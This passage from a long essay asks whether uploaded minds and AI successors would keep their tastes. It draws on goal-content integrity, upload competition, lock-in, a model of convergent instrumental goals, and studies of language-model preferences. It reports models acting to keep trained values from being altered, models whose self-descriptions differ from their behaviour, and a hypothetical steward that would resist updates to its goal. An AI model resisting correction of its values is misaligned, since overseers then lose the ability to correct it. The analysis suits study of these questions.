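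If most tastes are not final goals, a good simulation gives Ruth all she wants from a forest, and she will stop paying for the valley without any edit to her mind. She would have little reason to delete a liking she can satisfy so easily, so she is more likely to neglect real forests than to edit her tastes. Tastes that served a body she no longer has would be most at risk. Someone who loved hot baths because she was always cold, or coffee because she slept badly, might let the liking go in the first week and hardly think of it again.

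A Ruth who wants her tastes to change would find much more to do. She could add senses, test new enthusiasms on copies of herself, and adopt the ones that proved worthwhile. She might well outgrow her love of forests. But she would probably reject any edit that would end her explorations, such as one that gave her a permanent appetite for refrigerator hum.

Southan and colleagues argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. If they are right, knowing that these women are rational isn't enough to predict what any of them will do. We would also have to know how people like them choose.

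### Deciding as people decide

An upload would presumably inherit her original's way of making decisions as well as the things she wanted. Omohundro describes a mind that scores every future by its present goals, and few humans are so consistent. Bostrom observes that we often seem happy to let our final goals drift, and suggests this may be because we don't know precisely what they are. People also give some weight to who they will become, as Pettigrew did when he was thinking about adopting a child. Ruth might see that an edited copy was calm and absorbed in its work and want to be like that, much as people take up a hobby because a friend has come to enjoy it so much.

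The copying would not correct this habit. A programmer could build a machine with the realistic formula from the start, but Ruth would have to choose to adopt it, and she would make that choice in her old human way.

Koene (2011), in *Embracing competitive developments*, argues that some minds will learn to modify their own reward mechanisms as they gain new information, to get more reward over time. He sees evidence that humans have already started. Such a mind resembles the hedonistic agent, which changes its wants to suit whatever is easy to get. Koene regards this as dangerous, because a mind without a fixed purpose rooted in its intrinsic drives can slide into nihilism. He also thinks competition most favours minds with a consistent reward mechanism directed at survival. If he is right, minds that freely rewrite their rewards may be common for a while and then lose out to minds that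 don't.

In Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), Peer, originally a man called David Hawthorne, lives in the slums of the virtual world and freely keeps rewriting who he is. Farnell describes Peer giving himself one invented past after another until only the "faintest thread of memory" connects the people he has been. Peer eventually gives up the idea that one real person lasts through the changes.

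Peer can do this partly because he has abandoned all contact with the outside world. He no longer minds how slowly he runs, since nothing he cares about will happen without him. Ruth has a valley to look after and a planning committee that won't wait for her. Interests like hers give an upload a practical reason, which Peer lacks, to stay much the same from year to year. Egan decided what Peer would do, so the story isn't evidence of how many uploads would live as he does.

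It does raise the question of what would have to last for Ruth to survive. Bostrom suggests that software minds might swap memories and skills and redesign their personalities so freely that it would make more sense to track final values than bodies or memories. He calls the resulting lines "teleological threads". By that measure, a hundred quite different minds could form a single thread if each inherited the same love of forests. Peer's series of selves, linked by a little memory, might hardly count as a thread. Ruth need not accept this measure. She may want to go on walking in the woods with her own memories of them, and a stranger protecting the trees would not give her that.

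Most people in Ruth's position would probably leave the love alone, at least in the early years. Simulated walks would require few resources, early edits would be risky, and deleting the love would not by itself gain them anything. Edits would become more tempting as they became safer and as more of their friends had them.

If Ruth copies herself, she also has to decide what tastes her copies will have. Shulman notes that if a woman makes two copies and cares equally about both, she has a reason to make them care equally about each other. By the same logic, if Ruth wants forests to flourish, she should make sure her copies do too. But suppose she makes a copy to fill in tax returns for an afternoon. Because that copy will never have time for a walk, Ruth might remove its love of forests out of kindness while keeping her own. If a great many forest-loving uploads did this, most copies in the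 world wouldn't care about forests.

### When others can bid more

Tastes can also become rare in a population without anyone editing them out. In Shulman's argument, people keep copying skilled uploads as long as an upload can earn more than its hardware costs to rent. The extra copies push wages down and rents up until they are equal. An upload that lives on its wages then earns just enough to keep running, and a family of copies with even a modest advantage in productivity can outbid the others for hardware. This assumes perfect competition. Shulman doubts that one country's regulations would change the result, because an economy of uploads might double within weeks, and any country that held back would quickly fall behind.

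To see what this could do to a taste, suppose that every upload has 100 units to spend in each round of bidding, and that each family of copies gets hardware in proportion to its bids. Ruth and her copies spend 10 units on forests and bid 90. Another family doesn't care about forests and bids 100. If 99 uploads in every 100 love forests at the start, then after n rounds the number of indifferent uploads for each forest-lover is

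(1/99) × (100/90)^n.

This reaches 1 after about 44 rounds. After 87 rounds, only about one upload in a hundred loves forests. No one in this example has changed her mind or wanted forest-lovers to die out.

The fainter taste in our earlier example takes only about a ninth of a unit, so the two groups would need more than 4,000 rounds to become equal. Weak tastes last longest in this kind of competition because they take so little away from the bidding, though they are also the cheapest for a developer to buy.

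Shulman's market would be harsher than this example once wages had fallen to the cost of hardware. An upload with no savings who gave a tenth of her wages to a forest couldn't pay the rent. Ruth would be better off if she owned land or shares.

She might also avoid the problem by waiting. An unedited Ruth can carry out any plan that an indifferent one would. She could bid all 100 units now and turn to forests after the competition, when she might have millions of copies to help her. Her family is at a disadvantage because of the spending, which she can postpone. But an ancient wood may not last that long, and the competition may never end. Enjoyment is even harder to postpone, because a copy that won't exist next week can't enjoy anything later.

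In Shulman's view, the most productive uploads would be those willing to be deleted. An employer could save an upload when it is most alert, copy it for each short job, and delete each copy when its job is done. This might multiply output severalfold. Shulman calls groups of related copies that sacrifice themselves like this for shared aims "superorganisms." If Ruth is at her best just after a walk, her employer will save her then. A billion copies might love forests exactly as she does, but their taste would do nothing for forests, because each copy would finish its work and be deleted before it wanted another walk.

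Shulman also expects pressure to accept risky edits. If an edit makes uploads more productive but might change their values, those who refuse it may not be able to afford to exist. He cites Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), which warned that unrestrained competition among uploads could largely remove happiness, humour and even conscious experience from the future. A love of forests would be unlikely to survive such competition. This is the extreme case, and it depends on these traits being a real burden to the minds that have them.

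The economist Robin Hanson, who later wrote *The Age of Em* (2016) about uploads, disputes part of this in *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias. He accepts that uploads would compete, but doubts they would do so as large groups with identical values. Parts of a big system that adapt to different circumstances tend to develop different values, and finding and removing the differences may take a lot of resources. An employer who used only short-lived copies of one upload would also lose what each copy had learned, because there may be no easy way to merge their minds. Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could achieve most of what Shulman wants from shared values. For example, an upload could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for itself.

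Hanson also doubts that values separate neatly from the rest of a mind. If Ruth's love of forests draws on the same patience and eye for detail that make her good at her job, removing it might make her worse at the job, and competition would then favour leaving it in. Neither Hanson nor Shulman has uploads to study, so they can only guess how often this would happen.

He does expect that all the workers doing some range of tasks might be copies of one intensively trained upload. That upload's tastes would then spread by accident. If the best tax accountant in the world loved accordions, there could soon be ten million accountants who loved them too, provided that this didn't distract them. Competition could therefore make an odd taste very common, as well as making an expensive one rare. The bigger loss might be in variety, since those ten million accountants would replace people with many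 different tastes.

### Keeping a taste for a million years

Competition and drift need not determine which values last if people can deliberately hold values fixed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals, and institutions that pursue them, for at least millions of years.

Their case starts with storage. Computers can keep several copies of a record and go by the majority. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of getting a particular digit wrong, independently of the others, a majority of three copies will be wrong about three times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Keeping the copies far apart also protects the record from fires and earthquakes. An institution could preserve a whole uploaded mind this way and wake it up to ask what it thinks, which would reveal far more about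 Ruth's love of forests than any letter she could leave.

A perfect record doesn't prevent drift in a mind that is running, because the mind has to learn. Finnveden and colleagues note that humans seem to store their values across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, so new experiences can shift them. They suggest several precautions, which Ruth could adapt:

- She could wake a fresh copy of her original upload whenever she faced a major decision about her tastes, and tell it only what it needed to know.
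- She could wake several such copies and give them the arguments in different orders. If their verdicts depended on the order, she would have reason to distrust them all.
- She could take a majority vote among versions of herself with slightly different histories, which would cancel out changes that happened at random.

A vote wouldn't help if every version had drifted in the same direction, as they might after a century of simulated woods. Fresh copies would notice the drift, but they would lack whatever the others had learned in the meantime. If the older Ruths have decided that wildness matters more than trees, the original Ruth may see drift in what they consider a better understanding. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges this difficulty and says that what counts as drift will depend on the goal. An institution that feared drift enough could avoid the question by banning reflection on its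 goals, and in the extreme case by halting philosophy and technology altogether.

These methods would also have to work under the market competition Shulman describes. Frequent checking costs money, so a family of uploads that did a lot of it could lose out to one that did none. Finnveden and colleagues therefore rely on an institution powerful enough to stop rivals from overtaking it. Most of the world's economic and military powers might set it up together. They also suggest that no set of values would have a competitive advantage if AI systems became equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goals. Finnveden and colleagues mainly discuss what would be feasible and say much less about whether anyone would do it. They think it possible that almost no one would build an institution whose goals its founders could never change.

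The world's powers seem unlikely to do so to preserve a love of forests. But if Ruth cares about the trees, they wouldn't need to. They could protect the valley by law and employ guards who had no feelings about it, and she could then let her love fade without any loss to the forest. Only someone who wants the love itself to continue would need it locked in.

Even if Ruth hopes to keep changing, she might want something fixed, such as a rule that nobody may edit her without a year's notice. Finnveden and colleagues think a similar arrangement could be good for a whole society, with institutions that resist all changes except those made in a few approved ways, such as through democratic votes or moral reflection.

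The surest method they describe is to keep resetting a mind to an earlier state, though they warn that doing this to human minds would raise severe ethical problems. Someone who reset Ruth at the end of every month could keep her love of forests unchanged for a million years, but she would never get to know any one forest for longer than a month.

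## Whether AI successors would keep human tastes or their own

Ruth's upload had human tastes because it began as a copy of a human. An AI successor is an artificial mind that takes over a role or resources from humans or from an earlier AI, and it might begin with no human tastes. Suppose Ruth grows tired of managing her valley and hands the land and money to an AI successor called the steward. She may wonder whether the steward will keep whatever tastes it has, and whether it will have any of hers.

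Goal-content integrity applies directly only to what an AI steward already wants. A steward that wants beech woods to flourish has a reason to keep wanting that, but one that never cared about them has the same kind of reason to stay indifferent. An uploaded human mind would also have a reason to stay indifferent if the scan had missed the person's love of forests.

An AI successor may not like what humans like. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist probably never asked whether a giant bug would find her attractive, and treated her appeal as a property of the woman herself. Someone who expects any sufficiently intelligent successor to see the beauty of an old beech wood may be making the same mistake. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a mind whose only goal is to count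 grains of sand than one with human-like values. But he was writing in 2012, before companies trained models on large amounts of human writing, and that training might pass on some human tastes without anyone intending it.

The argument does bear on Ruth's tastes, because while she loves forests, she has a reason to choose a steward that will look after them, just as she has a reason to keep the love. A steward that guards its goals will want the same of its replacement. Suppose each new steward has a 5 per cent chance of losing the love of forests, and no later one regains it. The chance that the love survives twenty replacements is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. If each steward checks its replacement carefully enough to cut the risk to 1 per cent, the chance rises to 82 per cent. But the first steward to lose the love will have no reason to restore it, and will check that its own replacement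 is indifferent to forests too.

Makers will have less reason to pass on tastes they value only for the enjoyment. If Ruth values the valley only because she enjoys walking there, she needs a steward that cares about her walks, and it can sell the valley after she dies.

### Land that nobody in charge cares about

Perhaps an indifferent steward would simply leave the valley alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model to examine hopes of this kind. They divide the universe into n regions and let an agent's utility be the sum of its scores for each region's state:

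U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + … + U_n(s_n).

The agent is indifferent to region i if U_i gives every state of that region the same score. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. Some actions produce new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action that uses resources at first but later returns at least as many, as solar panels eventually generate the energy that went into making them.

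Suppose the valley offers a "cheap lunch" that needs only resources the steward's best plan leaves unused. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that a steward indifferent to the valley then has at least one best plan that takes resources from it. Another plan that spares the valley may be equally good. But if the valley's resources would let the steward do better in other regions than it could without them, every best plan takes something from the valley.

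A slight fondness for the valley may not change this. Every best plan still draws on the valley's resources if they would raise the steward's score elsewhere by more than the difference between its highest and lowest scores for the valley. For example, if the steward gives the valley 2 points in its best state and 0 in its worst, and could gain 5 points elsewhere, it will use the valley. The valley fares worse than the forests did in the earlier examples, where Ruth divided her money and gave forests a small share even when she loved them only faintly.

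The theorems don't establish how much the steward would take, since even gathering fallen branches would count. Benson-Tilsen and Soares therefore add an example, the Bit Universe, in which every region contains m bits, each set to 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to one region, and the others start with at least m zeros between them, every optimal plan burns all of that region's bits or all but one.

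An agent that does care about the region still changes it, turning the bits into 1s or burning them until at most one 0 remains. So a steward with strong tastes of its own could be as bad for Ruth's valley as an indifferent one. If it loved trees in straight rows, it might fell the old wood to replant it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also give rough figures for the energy available from land. A square metre receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre of land holds about 10^8 joules. The standing trees would therefore hold only about ten days' worth of sunlight, and an agent looking for energy would want the ground more than the timber. Ruth's 1,000 hectares receive about 10^14 joules a day. The far greater supply of energy in space wouldn't protect the valley, because the steward can collect that as well. It would leave the valley alone only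 if clearing it took more resources than it yielded.

All this assumes that the agent finds the best possible plan and that nobody can stop it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call their model simple, and accept that an agent will trade with others as long as it gains more by trading than by taking. Ruth's valley could survive for years under an indifferent steward if the law protected it, or if visitors paid to walk there. A steward that cared about what Ruth wants would also have a reason to spare the valley, even if it didn't find the valley beautiful.

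### A liking for owls

No steward of this kind exists, but language models already learn from the output of other models. "Subliminal Learning" (Cloud et al., 2025) reported that a taste can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. "Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact" (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with several animals. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student never sees the instruction about owls, but when asked for its favourite animal, it may say "owl" more often than it did before training.

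Cloud and colleagues found that teacher and student need to share a base model, the trained network from which both start. This partly explains the result. The instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. In a student with the same network, an adjustment that reproduces those numbers may also make "owl" a more likely answer, but in a different network the numbers and the answer needn't be connected. Ruth's love of forests presumably couldn't reach the steward this way, however many of her old accounts it read. That love would have to come from what she and other people wrote about forests, or from deliberate training.

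Nief and colleagues also found the effect fragile. Alibaba's small Qwen model named owls in 1.3 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it named them in 21.4 per cent if the test began with the introduction used in the training examples, which identified the model as Qwen. It named them in only 1.0 per cent with no introduction, and in 1.6 per cent with one that identified the model as ChatGPT. The student's liking for owls depended on the introduction, much as Mr B.'s love of Johnny Cash depended on his stimulator and lapsed when it ran down.

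The effect also depended on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the network, and found little or no transfer when the add-on was too small or too large. The transfer disappeared when they retrained the whole network, and they saw almost none in a Llama model. Cloud and colleagues had found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so the disagreement is hard to settle.

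These experiments do concern tastes, and Nief and colleagues found noisier but broadly similar results for favourite trees and bands. But they show only that a student answers "owl". They didn't test whether it would do anything for owls or try to keep its liking for them.

### What models choose

A model needs fairly consistent preferences before we can ask whether it would protect them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices, allowing each outcome's score to vary somewhat between answers. The fit was better for larger models. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, like the traveller's preferences among Memphis, New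 York and Chicago. Omohundro expected minds to remove such loops by rewriting themselves, but these models had few loops without any self-rewriting.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston. The largest models gave their own highest-utility answer more than 60 per cent of the time. However, a model might name a painting because people write about it more than the others, rather than because of any taste of its own.

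In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) criticised earlier research for relying on choices without consequences, in which a model that preferred a kayak, for example, never got one. They had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. The models preferred shorter lists more strongly when the work was tedious, such as converting Roman numerals, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Real estate tasks were among their least favourite. More capable models again had more consistent preferences.

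The closest thing to a taste in these experiments was a preference for what the researchers call "leisure". They let models write freely, composed questions that would elicit similar writing, and mixed these questions with real ones from Quora. Nearly every model showed the strongest preference for the leisure questions. This could be a taste for certain subjects, or the models may just favour questions whose answers they were already likely to produce. It is also unclear whether converting a hundred numerals is a burden for a model, as it would be for a person.

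In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied choices with no right answer, between two numbers, two first names or two invented cities. For each kind of item, they presented 200 pairs in both orders and worded the question in 50 ways, for a total of 20,000 comparisons per model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the item with each feature. Google released Gemini 3 Flash after Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-5 Mini comes from OpenAI.

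| Feature | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger number | 70 | 78 | 76 |
| Name that starts with a vowel | 76 | 74 | 74 |
| Name more common among babies in 2020 | 72 | 75 | 67 |
| Name more common among babies in 1960 | 40 | 34 | 34 |

The newer Gemini has much the same preferences as the older one, but so does a rival company's model. The most likely explanation is that all three learned from similar text, not that the older Gemini passed on or protected its tastes. Mazeika and colleagues suggest the same explanation for their finding that larger models' utilities resemble one another.

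The wording of the question also mattered. When Blumer and colleagues asked which item a model would "put first", it overwhelmingly chose the one that came first in the alphabet or on the number line. Some preferences reversed between wordings that a person would treat as equivalent, but others were steadier. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured cities with names from mythology, and disliked those named after medieval trades, under almost every wording. If the steward's liking for beeches depended on how someone phrased the question, it would be hard to say which preference it had reason to protect.

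Some apparent preferences may come from the order in which the items are presented. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, picked whichever name came first 82 per cent of the time. Researchers usually present each pair in both orders to cancel this bias, but a model that always picks the first option will then choose each item exactly half the time and look indifferent. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports a small trial with eight matters of taste, including a café name, a colour pairing and a melody. The results for Anthropic's Opus model could have come from indifference or from choosing by position.

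The same paper found that moral choices shifted with the language of the question, much as choices between names shifted with its wording, which is a reason not to blame this instability on taste alone. Translating 18 dilemmas about values into English moved the models' probabilities of choosing an option by about 0.20 on average and changed between two and six of each model's answers.

### Whether the tastes are ours

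Models could have steady tastes that no human shares. *Understanding Machine Taste* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared how different models rank the songs and music videos of 14 Korean girl groups. The study ran 373 songs through six versions of audio models and 278 videos, without sound, through 28 versions of vision models. Each model compared a work only with others by the same group.

To measure agreement, the researchers used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. It ranged from 0.137 to 0.427 for songs and from 0.470 to 0.769 for videos. Those ranges aren't directly comparable, because W tends to be higher by chance when there are fewer judges. If m is the number of judges, the average correlation between two of them is

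(mW − 1)/(m − 1).

By this measure, agreement between the models ranged from −0.04 to 0.31 for songs, depending on the group, and from 0.45 to 0.76 for videos. So the models largely agreed about how videos look but hardly agreed about how songs sound. The songs that the audio models ranked highest in a group often weren't the ones whose videos the vision models ranked highest.

The vision models' favourites also tended to have more views on YouTube, though the strength of the link varied between groups. This is some evidence that the models have absorbed human tastes, or at least learned what an expensive and popular video looks like. The evidence for writing is weaker. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found that even the best models had only modest success at judging purely subjective qualities of writing, and that a model's accuracy could vary greatly between genres.

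A steward that learned its tastes this way would probably acquire something like the average of what people publish and click on. It might love sunlit clearings with a path through the middle, because people often photograph them, and want to remove the rotting trunks that Ruth likes best. If most stewards learned from the same pictures, they might make valleys all over the world look alike.

### What models say about being changed

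Mazeika and colleagues tested something close to goal-content integrity. Suppose a model scores one outcome at 9 and another at 3. The researchers described a future in which the model would prefer the second outcome, then had it compare that future with other outcomes to get a score for the reversal. An agent that guards its goals should dislike a reversal more when the gap between the two original scores is larger. Larger models fitted this pattern better than smaller ones.

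Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that the models actively resist changes to their values. A model may also have been trained on Omohundro and Bostrom, or on stories about machines that refuse to change, and be repeating what AIs are supposed to want. Because the pairs came from the general list of outcomes, the result doesn't show whether the models would mind losing a taste as much as a moral value.

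Experimenters have also found that some models acted to keep trained values from being altered, although the values at stake were moral ones.

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with new models, include which tasks the models chose when given a choice. According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos report such preferences on only five dimensions, none of which is a taste: helpfulness, harmlessness, difficulty, urgency and agency.

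If a developer asked a model whether it would mind having its tastes changed, the answer would be hard to interpret, because companies train models in how to talk about themselves. Whether the model welcomed the change or objected to it, it might be giving the answer its training rewarded. *AI Revealed Preferences* cites a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues in which different models described their values in nearly the same way but often didn't behave as they had described.

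Researchers could test tastes more directly by training a model to have one and then offering to remove it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training data for unpopular tastes in art, music, colours, architecture and atmosphere, with eight either-or choices to check whether a model has acquired them. A model trained to love concrete towers could choose between further training that would reverse this taste and training that would change something it had shown no preference about. The researchers would have to carry out whichever it chose. As with Helen's two pills, they could repeat the offer with a moral value that the model held about as firmly, and see whether it protected only the moral value.

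### Keeping a taste on file

Ruth might not need the steward to share her taste if it had an accurate record of that taste. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) describes a system that interviews a person about what she finds beautiful and then predicts how she will rate images. The paper suggests that such a model could preserve someone's aesthetic values, but acknowledges that preferences people can't put into words are difficult to capture. Ruth might be able to say that she loves old trees but not why one clearing moves her and the next doesn't.

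Even a perfect record of Ruth's tastes wouldn't make the steward care about them. An indifferent steward could predict exactly how much she would hate a solar farm in the valley and still build one. To prevent this, Ruth would have to give it the final goal of keeping the valley as she would like it, according to the record. Goal-content integrity would then give the steward a reason to protect that goal, even if it had no taste in landscape itself.

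She should word the goal carefully, because the record describes her taste on the day of the interview. If Ruth later came to prefer salt marsh, the steward would have a reason to keep planting beeches and to stop her from updating the file.
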